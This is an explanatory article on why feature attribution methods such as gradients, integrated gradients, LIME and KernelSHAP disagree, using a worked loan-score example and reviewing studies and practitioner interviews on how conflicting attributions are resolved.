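# How practitioners resolve disagreeing feature attributions

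## How attribution methods work and why they can disagree

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one of a model's predictions. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the attribution might put most of the weight on a short credit history and a little on the size of the loan. Data scientists use attributions to debug their models and to explain decisions to customers and managers. The models are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which are too complex to interpret directly, so data scientists run a separate method on the trained model to calculate the scores.

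Many such methods exist, and two of them often disagree about the same prediction. They may put different features at the top, order the same features differently, or differ on whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down. Common advice is to decide what one wants to know about the prediction and then use a method suited to that question. A modest number of interviews, surveys and experiments bear on whether practitioners do this or go by familiarity, reputation and fit with what they expected. Understanding those studies requires knowing what the methods compute and when two conflicting answers can both be right.

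### Six methods and one loan score

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six popular methods, and a model small enough to work by hand is enough to show what each of them does. Let a loan score be

min(years employed, 2) + 0.5 × savings.

The score is one point per year of employment, up to two years, plus half a point per unit of savings. The applicant has 4 years of employment and 2 units of savings, so the score is 2 + 1 = 3. Some methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare against. The baseline here is (0, 0), no employment and no savings, which scores 0. Attributions below are written as pairs, with employment first.

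The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. At four years, the employment part of the score is flat, so its gradient is 0. The gradient for savings is 0.5, so the attribution is (0, 0.5).

Gradient times input multiplies each of those rates by the feature's value, which gives (0 × 4, 0.5 × 2) = (0, 1). In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output. But this model's slope changes at two years of employment, so the product for employment is 0 even though employment added two points.

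SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies. This is meant to smooth out neural network gradients that change sharply from one input to the next. In the loan example, a copy has a non-zero employment gradient only if the noise reduces employment to below two years. With a standard deviation of one year, this happens in about 2 percent of copies, and the result is (0.02, 0.5). With a standard deviation of three years, the result is about (0.25, 0.5), assuming the formula also applies to negative years of employment.

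Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. Between (0, 0) and (4, 2), the employment gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and employment gets 0.5 × 4 years = 2. Savings get 0.5 × 2 = 1. Together these attributions equal 3, the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to this difference if the model is smooth almost everywhere.

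LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around one input and reports the coefficients. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the method draws altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and weights the copies by their closeness to the original. The user sets the width of this weighting. A simplified version for the loan score drops the weights, spreads years evenly from 0 to 8, and varies savings independently. The best-fitting straight line through the bent employment curve has a slope of 5/32, so the attribution is about (0.16, 0.5).

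KernelSHAP belongs to the SHAP family of methods, which use Shapley values, a rule from game theory, to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features. The rule switches features from their baseline value to their actual value one at a time, records the change in output at each switch, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the two-feature example, employment raises the score from 0 to 2 if switched first and from 1 to 3 if switched second, an increase of 2 each time. Savings adds 1 in either order, so the attribution is again (2, 1). The full calculation is infeasible with many features because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee therefore estimate the values by regression in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, KernelSHAP, is a linear LIME on features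 that are either on or off, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

| Method | Years employed | Savings | Top feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | savings |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 | savings |
| SmoothGrad (noise of one year) | 0.02 | 0.5 | savings |
| LIME (even spread, no weights) | 0.16 | 0.5 | savings |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | years employed |
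| KernelSHAP | 2 | 1 | years employed |

### Conflicting answers that are both right

The top feature changes with the method, although every line of the table is calculated correctly for the same applicant and model. The gradient measures how a small change in each feature would affect the score. An applicant who hopes to raise the score needs to know that another month of work adds nothing and that more savings would help. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP divide the difference from the baseline score among the features. A loan officer who wonders why this person scored 3 rather than 0 needs to know that employment supplied two of the three points. The wide linear fit describes how the score tends to rise across a range of applicants, most of them already past the two-year mark.

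The methods also report scores in different units. A gradient or a LIME slope is a rate, in points per year or per unit of savings. Measuring employment in months instead of years changes the 0.16 to 0.013 but leaves the 2 in (2, 1) unchanged. Patel (2026) had the same problem when comparing KernelSHAP with LIME on census data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The SHAP scores were in units of probability and the LIME scores were slopes per standard deviation of the training data, so only rescaled scores or rankings could be compared.

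Sundararajan and colleagues object to the gradient because they think any attribution method should satisfy an axiom they call sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Their counterexample, like the loan score, is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat, with the input on the flat part. The gradient there is zero even though the feature produced the entire output. This is a serious objection to reading a gradient as a list of what mattered. But the axiom is defined relative to a baseline, so it presupposes that the user wants to explain a difference in outputs. An applicant deciding what to do next month needs to know whether a small change in the feature would affect the score, and a gradient of zero correctly indicates that it would not.

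The same method can also answer different questions depending on its settings. If we compare the same applicant with someone who has 3 years of employment and 1 unit of savings, both integrated gradients and KernelSHAP return (0, 0.5), because only the difference in savings affects the score. Savings now rank first. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, treats this dependence on the baseline as useful, since different baselines can serve different scientific questions. LIME's result similarly depends on how the inputs are sampled. If the sampled years run only from 2 to 6, the slope for employment drops to 0 and LIME reproduces the gradient. If each feature is instead either on or off, with "off" meaning zero, the linear fit returns (2, 1), the same as KernelSHAP with a zero baseline.

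Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because employment and savings contribute separately, but they don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value and determines the output all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values split the increase evenly, because neither feature raises the output while the other is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were proposing integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

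*GRANITE* (2026), drawing on earlier work, lists interactions of this sort and correlation between features as the two main sources of disagreement. To illustrate correlation, suppose the bank also records age, which the loan score ignores but which tends to rise with years employed. One version of SHAP fills in a missing feature without regard to the others, so age gets zero credit. Another fills it in with values typical of people who share the known features, so age can get credit for the information it carries about employment. Which version is better depends on whether the user wants to understand the model's formula or what can be inferred from each feature about the likely prediction.

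Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods differ in their baseline, how they remove features or the path they take between inputs, the disagreement reflects those choices and is not evidence about the model.

### Answers that are simply wrong

Some disagreements come from computational error. The pair (0, 1) in the table is correct for gradient times input. But software approximates integrated gradients by sampling the gradient at evenly spaced points along a line, and if a user sets the number of points to one, at the end of the line, the output for the loan applicant is also (0, 1). That is wrong for integrated gradients, because the scores should add up to 3, not 1. Five points give (1.6, 1) and twenty-five give (1.92, 1), approaching the true (2, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within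 5 percent of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is off.

Sampling noise also distorts attributions, but less visibly. KernelSHAP usually compares the input with a set of past cases and averages over them, and users draw a small sample of those cases for speed. Suppose half of all past applicants had no employment, half had two years or more, and everyone held one unit of savings. Against the full set, our applicant's attribution is (1, 0.5) for employment and savings. A sample of two past applicants has a one in four chance of containing only long-employed people, which changes the attribution to (0, 0.5) and ranks savings first. With a sample of ten, the chance of that reversal is about 5 percent, and with a hundred it practically never happens.

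Real models have more features, and their scores are often close together, so a hundred cases may not be enough. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, the top three features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history. To see how common this is, they ran SHAP five times per case, each time with a fresh sample of 100 past cases. For one neural network trained on a large consumer credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs, so how often runs disagree depends heavily on the data and the model. When two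 runs rank different features first, at most one can be right about the full set of past cases.

LIME adds noise of its own because it draws its copies at random. Patel repeatedly explained the same 120 people's predictions, changing only the random seed, and the share of the attribution that LIME gave to age varied about five times as much as the share KernelSHAP gave it. Rankings were more stable, with a typical correlation between reruns of 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. These figures apply to Patel's settings, which did not give the two methods equal computing effort.

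Attributions that are stable across reruns can still be poor. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a fixed number of cluster averages, a common shortcut that makes reruns agree much more closely. On the large credit dataset, the shortcut's top three features differed markedly from those computed against the full data in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers point out that a condensed set of past cases is, strictly, a different baseline. The result is therefore an error for a user who meant to compare against everyone in the data, as most users of the shortcut presumably do.

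LIME's straight line may also fit the model poorly. In the loan example, the line accounts for only about 48 percent of the variation in the employment part of the score. In Patel's runs, the typical fit accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in the model's output near the person in question, and a fifth of the fits accounted for less than half. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may bend too sharply near the input for any linear explanation to be faithful, and proposed showing users an estimate of the fit.

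Some methods fail whatever their settings. The standard example is guided backpropagation, which draws heat maps over images. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random values, erasing everything it had learned. The heat maps looked much the same as before, so they largely don't show the model's reasoning. The gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all passed the test. Sarpong and Commey list no result for LIME or KernelSHAP.

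It is harder to say how much of the disagreement in practice is harmless. Krishna and colleagues mostly removed sampling noise by increasing the number of samples until the results settled, or by using far more than usual, and the six methods still conflicted on real data. They measured agreement in ways based on what data scientists had told them. On their two tabular datasets, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is roughly what one would expect if methods that measure rates agree with each other, as do methods that measure contributions. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, where both worked with patches that were either present or absent, but much less on tables and text.

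Krishna and colleagues lean towards a more pessimistic reading. They found that disagreement was at least as strong for their neural network as for the simpler logistic regression, and they suggest that complex models may lead different methods to produce "differently false explanations". The pairings favour the milder account, at least for the four gradient-based methods, but they do not rule out that some of the remaining conflicts involve an attribution that is wrong even by its own method's definition. A person comparing two conflicting bar charts cannot tell from the charts alone whether either contains such an error.

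## The advice to choose a method by the question asked

Krishna and colleagues end their paper with a cautious version of the common advice for someone facing two such charts. They call resolving disagreements an active area of research, and suggest that "one approach" is to define the goal of an explanation first and then choose the method that best meets it. They prefer a systematic choice to an ad hoc one because people use these explanations in high-stakes decisions.

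As an example, they cite a framework from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). The framework gives the advice a mathematical basis but not independent support, because Han and Lakkaraju also worked on the Krishna paper.

### Choosing by neighbourhood

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods, including the six in the loan example, are all doing versions of the same thing. Each one replaces the complex model f with a linear model g that imitates it on inputs related to the one in question. The method picks the g that minimises

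the average over ξ of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ),

where x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and ℓ measures how badly g matches f on the changed input. The methods differ in how they change the input, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and in whether g has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | How it changes the input | What g must match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | slopes |
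| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | scales the whole input by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | scales the whole input by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | sets some features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | sets some features to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
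| Occlusion | switches one feature at a time | outputs |

LIME here switches features on and off. The LIME result for the loan score came from varying the years continuously, so it is closer to C-LIME, a variant for continuous features.

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well g fits in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its error is at least as large as the gap between f and the best possible linear model. In the loan example, a flat line describes the effect of employment perfectly for anyone with more than two years of work, but it is wrong by two points for someone with no work history. They conclude that it is "futile" to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

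They also found that the best method on a benchmark depends on how the benchmark alters the features. They trained a neural network on life expectancy data from the World Health Organization and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. For each method, they altered the features it ranked as least important and measured how far the prediction moved, which should be very little if the method is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A practitioner who uses a benchmark to avoid choosing a question is therefore relying on the one its designers chose.

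For practical guidance, Han and colleagues add a requirement they call model recovery, which says that if the model is linear, the method should return the model's coefficients. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this requirement, and integrated gradients and gradient times input would meet it if they left out the multiplication by the input. For yes-or-no features, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. For other discrete features, they find none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one.

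This requirement seems to favour one question over another. The savings part of the loan score is linear, with a coefficient of 0.5. The gradient returns 0.5 and passes, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP return 1 and fail. But 1 is the correct answer for a loan officer who wants to know how many points the applicant's savings supplied. The no free lunch theorem is a better guide here than the recommendations. Han and colleagues say that choosing among suitable methods means finding the neighbourhood that fits the context, but they leave users to work out the hardest step, which is how to get from an everyday question to a neighbourhood.

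### Choosing between versions of SHAP

A user who has settled on SHAP still has to choose what to compare the prediction with. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) illustrates this with a model that recommends movers for hire. It recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. Ninety percent of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, three methods give different attributions, all of them exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP gives 0.1 to his sex and nothing to lifting, because it compares his score of 1 with the average applicant's 0.9. IME, an older method, compares him with an even mix of men and women and gives 0.5 to his sex. SHAP as originally defined gives 0.05 to each feature, because knowing that an applicant lifts well reveals that he is a man.

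Merrick and Taly propose treating an attribution as the answer to a contrastive question, such as why this applicant got this score when those others got a different one. Their procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", starts with the choice of contrast. They draw on psychological research, as does *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which cites the finding that people explain events by answering "Why P rather than Q?"

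In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. They compare the two versions of SHAP from the example of the applicant's age. Interventional SHAP gives no credit to a feature the model ignores, but conditional SHAP (which they call observational) can give it some. They recommend interventional SHAP for understanding a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the world from the data.

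Their example of the former is a bank. They trained a logistic regression model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of SHAP, then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

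That result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about real applicants, who cannot change their age to the average. It still illustrates the advice well, because if the question is which of these changes would move the model's output most, interventional SHAP gives the answer by definition.

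For the scientific case, Chen and colleagues took real gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did, because it spread credit to the genes left out. But interventional SHAP did about as well when applied to a model that spread weight across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours, so it is sometimes better to train a different model than to change the attribution method.

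The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP also matters for detecting bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model did use. They suggest that this could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers had excluded. Merrick and Taly see the same behaviour as a danger because, in the hiring example, it makes a model that uses only sex appear to rely equally on lifting. An auditor needs the interventional version to check whether the model uses sex directly, but may learn more from the conditional version about whether it relies on a stand-in for sex.

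### A protocol for conflicting results

Sarpong and Commey offer a protocol for people who already have two conflicting attributions. The user first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Two attributions are not directly comparable if one explains the bank's score and the other the probability of approval, or if one scores individual pixels and the other scores patches of an image.

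The next step is to compare the baselines and how each method handles missing features. Two colleagues can differ on these even with the same software, because TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, offers both an interventional and a conditional-style calculation. In the loan example, this step resolves the conflict between the gradient's (0, 0.5) and KernelSHAP's (2, 1), because KernelSHAP compares the applicant with a baseline and the gradient does not. Sarpong and Commey write of a similar pair that "it would be strange if they agreed".

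If the settings match, the user reruns each method with much more computation to estimate the error in its original result. This exposes the error in the integrated gradients run that seemed to conflict with KernelSHAP because it sampled only one point.

A conflict counts as a substantive disagreement only if it survives all these checks. One candidate is the conflict between integrated gradients and Shapley values on min(x₁, x₂), where they divide the credit differently despite sharing a baseline. But they also take different paths from the baseline to the input, so by Sarpong and Commey's reasoning this conflict too reflects the methods rather than the model. Methods that matched in all choices like these would produce attributions that differed little.

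The protocol therefore helps users catch errors and explain why two results differ, but it does not help them choose between the results. For that, Sarpong and Commey give the usual advice that the choice of method depends on which of these settings match the user's intended question.

### What following the advice would look like

An observer could tell whether practitioners follow the advice by looking for three things:

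1. They state what they want to know about the prediction before they see the results.
2. They can say which method answers that question, and why.
3. They treat the other result as an answer to a different question, unless they find an error in it.

Suppose an adviser wants to know what the loan applicant could do next month to raise the score. She writes down that question, chooses the gradient because it measures the effect of small changes, and gets (0, 0.5). A colleague shows her KernelSHAP's values, (2, 1). She replies that these values explain how the applicant's score got from 0 to 3, and she still recommends saving more, so she meets all three conditions.

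Suppose an analyst opens both charts without a question in mind. He finds it odd that four years of work should count for nothing, so he decides that the gradient is unreliable and keeps the KernelSHAP chart. He meets none of the conditions, although a loan officer asking why the score was 3 rather than 0 would have had a good reason to choose the same chart. A tally of which methods people pick is therefore weak evidence of whether they follow the advice, and their reasons for picking them are better evidence.

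The question should come before the method because a practitioner can easily invent one afterwards that suits the answer they prefer. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious practitioner could justify unfair decisions by picking whichever of several conflicting explanations suits their aims. An honest practitioner could do the same without noticing. A team doesn't need a new question for every prediction, though. If it fixed its question at the start of a project and chose a method to match, it has followed the advice, even if it now runs that method by habit.

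A reason for choosing a method should connect what the method computes to what the user wants to know. SHAP's popularity does not do this. Data type is a borderline case because Han and colleagues base recommendations on it, but they distinguish between continuous, binary and other discrete features, and a single table can contain all three.

### Objections to the advice

People often have several questions at once. Chen and colleagues' rejected applicants want to know both why the bank turned them down and what they would have to change. The answers can differ. In the loan example, employment supplied most of the score, but only savings would raise it. The natural solution is to use a method for each question and label the results. *Why do explanations fail?* notes that conflicting explanations can be useful together if each is faithful to the model. However, using several methods takes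 more work, and two charts may confuse a customer more than one would.

*GRANITE* instead looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. Suppose a model outputs 3x₁x₂, where x₁ averages zero and x₂ is equally often 1 and −1, independently of x₁. A method that considers x₁ alone gives it no credit, because its effects when x₂ is 1 and when x₂ is −1 cancel out. A method that measures what x₁ adds when x₂ is already known gives it 3x₁x₂. Among cases where x₂ is 1, both methods give it 3x₁. Grouping the cases removes the conflict but narrows the question, because the methods now compare each case only with others in its group.

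A more serious difficulty is that experts disagree about which method answers which question. Chen and colleagues prefer interventional SHAP for a bank explaining its loan decisions. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost every purpose, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional SHAP for risk management. They object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends the interventional version in court and the conditional one in a hospital, but rejects Chen and colleagues' reasoning, arguing that conditional SHAP is true to the model as well as the data. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate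 as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calculates and compares both versions.

The advice can rule out some methods even though it is incomplete. Someone who wants to know whether a feature appears in the model's formula should not use conditional SHAP, regardless of what experts decide about banks. It would also be unfair to hold practitioners to a standard that researchers have not agreed on. A data scientist who gives a relevant reason for choosing conditional SHAP is following the advice, even if Chen and colleagues would have chosen differently.

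Finally, a method may fail to answer the question people commonly use it for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which treat separate features separately. It proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, no rule for reading these scores can reliably beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

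In the loan example, suppose x years of work could add min(x, 2), x/2 or min(x, 6 − x) points to the score. With a baseline of zero, all three formulas add 2 points for an applicant with four years, so integrated gradients and SHAP give employment a score of 2 each time. But the formulas can't be told apart from that attribution, even though a fifth year would add nothing under the first, add half a point under the second and subtract a point under the third.

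The theorem is about the worst case, and a user who knows, for example, that a model is linear can do better. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that users learn nothing new about a model from common explanations unless they can assume that the model is fairly simple or stable.

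Choosing a method by the question asked can help a user notice that a method is unsuitable, though it does not make that method work. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task concretely, because the simple approach of running the model repeatedly on altered inputs may then be enough. If the applicant asks what the score would have been with one year of employment instead of four, the gradient wrongly indicates no change, and KernelSHAP's 2 points are for a drop to zero years. Running the model with one year gives a score of 2, one point lower.

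## Interviews with 25 data scientists about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for 30 minutes each to learn how often they encounter conflicting attributions at work and what they regard as a conflict. In these semi-structured interviews, the interviewer started from prepared questions but could follow up on the answers. Krishna and colleagues released a preprint in 2022 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.

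### Who took part and what they reported

All 25 data scientists worked for technology or financial services companies in the United States. They used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods in their daily work to understand models and to explain them to customers and managers. Sixteen had more than two years of experience with these methods, and the other nine had about 8 to 12 months.

The published interview questions cover how often the data scientists use several methods on the same prediction, what counts as a disagreement between two explanations, and how often they encounter one. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always use several methods and 21 said they have often run into disagreement, so at least 18 said both.

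These figures are self-reports, and "often" could mean every week or a few times a year. The interviews left no record of actual cases, so no one can check how many of the remembered conflicts came from sampling noise or a wrong setting. Everyone interviewed already used explanation methods regularly, so the counts are weak evidence about data scientists who run SHAP occasionally and never compare it with anything. Even if the 25 were a random sample of regular users, 21 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share of about 65 to 94 percent.

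None of the published interview questions covers what the person wanted to find out about the prediction. This matters because someone who chooses a method according to the question they want answered may also use several methods, one for each question. The interviews show that these data scientists are familiar with disagreement, but not how they resolve it. Krishna and colleagues studied that in a separate experiment, in which people chose between conflicting explanations.

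### What the interviewees counted as disagreement

Twenty-one of the 25 data scientists said that two explanations disagree if their top features differ. They called the top features "the most critical piece of information" in their daily work, and they usually look at the first 5 to 10. Nineteen mentioned direction (whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down), and 18 mentioned the order of the top features. Sixteen also look at the relative order of particular features that interest them. One often checks whether salary matters more than credit score in loan approvals, and counts a difference on that as a disagreement.

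Another interviewee recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the denial and another showed it counting against the denial. This person said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This is a sensible way to test the model, because a model that rewards bankruptcy probably has a fault. But the test needs a faithful explanation, and the interviewee had two to choose from. Someone who kept the first because bankruptcy ought to count against an applicant would be choosing by plausibility and could miss a real fault in the model. The published remark does not include which explanation the interviewee went on to use.

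Two correct attributions can also conflict in direction, although this looks more like an error than a conflict of order does. In the loan example, the gradient for savings is +0.5, because more savings would raise the score. But if the applicant, who has 2 units of savings, is compared with someone who has 3 units and the same employment, KernelSHAP gives savings −0.5, because having less savings lowers the applicant's score by half a point. In a linear model, a gradient and a SHAP value have opposite signs whenever a feature that affects the output is below its baseline value, so such conflicts should be common.

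### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. The invented example below shows how they work. Two methods rank five features of a loan application by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. A plus means the feature pushed the prediction towards approval.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | income (+) | income (+) |
| 2 | savings (+) | savings (−) |
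| 3 | debt (−) | years employed (+) |
| 4 | years employed (+) | debt (−) |
| 5 | age (+) | age (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top k features of each list, and k is 4 here. The other two use a set of features the user selects, in this case all five.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 4/4 = 1 |
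| Sign agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share that appear in both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.9 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 9/10 = 0.9 |

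Debt and years employed swap ranks, so they count towards feature agreement but not rank agreement. Savings keeps its rank but changes sign. Only income counts towards signed rank agreement, the strictest measure.

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here d is 1 for debt and for years employed and 0 for the rest, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. For the pairwise measure, five features form ten pairs, and the two methods order only one pair differently, debt and years employed.

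So the same two charts score anywhere from 0.25 to 1, depending on the measure. The scores also depend on k. If k is 3, feature agreement falls to 0.67, because debt drops out of one list and years employed drops out of the other. Rank agreement rises to 0.67.

Rank agreement also gives no credit for near misses. Krishna and colleagues tried a softer version in which a feature loses 1/k of its credit for every place it moves, which raises the score in the example from 0.5 to 0.875. Agreement on real data was also higher with the softer version, and they acknowledge that the extent of disagreement depends on the measure.

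### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four datasets. One of them, COMPAS, covers 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, such as age and number of prior crimes. The models had to predict whether a commercial algorithm used by judges had rated the defendant a high or low risk for reoffending. Six methods make 15 pairs, and for a neural network, 10 of those pairs produced negatively correlated rankings for at least some defendants.

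On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher on average than the other measures. Much of this difference could arise because the measures produce different scores by chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three features. Two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 and a pairwise rank agreement of 0.5, but a rank agreement of only 0.14 and a rank correlation of zero.

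The methods disagreed as much or more on German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features leave more ways for two rankings to differ. Their follow-up only partly supports this. When they added datasets with 54 and 128 features, they saw no drastic change overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the 128-feature dataset.

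For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network to sort sentences from AG News, a collection of news articles, by topic. Each word is a feature, and they compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, which they describe as severe disagreement. But rank agreement gives no credit for a word that is sixth in one list and seventh in the other. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was higher, reaching 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 for random rankings.

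*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) gives an example of explanations that look similar to a reader even though their rankings are almost uncorrelated. Several methods highlighted roughly the same words in a film review, and nearly all of them marked "technically" as important, but the average correlation between their rankings was 0.01.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) had already found low agreement on text. It compared LIME, integrated gradients and three related methods on five language tasks, using Kendall's tau, which is pairwise rank agreement rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods put about 63 percent of word pairs in the same order. The figure was about 71 percent for an older type of network and about 55 percent for DistilBERT, a small transformer, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

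In Krishna and colleagues' results, agreement between methods varied most when they explained an image classifier's predictions for 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also agreed very little, including pairs that had matched well on tabular data.

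Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible because an image has tens of thousands of pixels, and the order of the unimportant ones is probably close to arbitrary. But the two comparisons also involve different methods, so we cannot separate the effect of pixels from that of gradients. A fairer test would add up the pixel scores within each region and compare the totals.

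### Different scores but the same ranking

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns Shapley values. So they didn't treat unequal scores as a disagreement, but they did expect the rankings to match. "The explanations should agree on what are the most important features," one of them said, and complained that they don't.

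These two views are hard to reconcile. The interviewees saw that the methods calculate different quantities, which is the basis for the advice to choose a method by the question. But they seem to have treated this as a difference in units, which ranking would remove. Ranking countries by population and by area also removes the units, yet Canada ranks much higher by area. Similarly, the gradient ranks features by slope and KernelSHAP ranks them by contribution. Expecting the same order from every method assumes that they all measure the same thing.

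The explanation that Krishna and colleagues report describes SHAP values as adding up to the probability of the predicted class. In fact, they add up to the difference between that probability and the baseline probability. This small slip could be shorthand, by the interviewees or by the researchers. It may be relevant, though, because someone who forgets that SHAP values are measured relative to a baseline overlooks one of the main reasons why SHAP might rank features differently from another method.

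Researchers have made the same assumption. Neely and colleagues describe a practice they call "agreement as evaluation", in which a new explanation method is judged by how well its rankings match those of established methods. They reject it because a ranking captures only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) say it is a misconception in the field that there is a single best explanation technique. They point out that auditing a model, debugging it and helping someone contest a decision may each need a different technique.

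The same measure can therefore be interpreted in opposite ways. *CID* (2025) proposes an importance score based on counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's prediction. On a diabetes dataset, feature agreement for the top four features was 0.84 between SHAP and LIME, but only 0.53 between the new score and LIME. The paper presents the lower figure as a sign that the new score offers complementary information, whereas the interviewees would have called it a disagreement.

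It is more reasonable to expect similar rankings, as the interviewees did, from LIME and SHAP than from SHAP and a gradient. Patel notes that the standard LIME software by default divides each numerical feature into quartiles and scores whether the input falls in a given one. For the loan applicant, the result would be closer to the effect of long versus short employment than to the effect of one more month. That is nearer to what SHAP measures.

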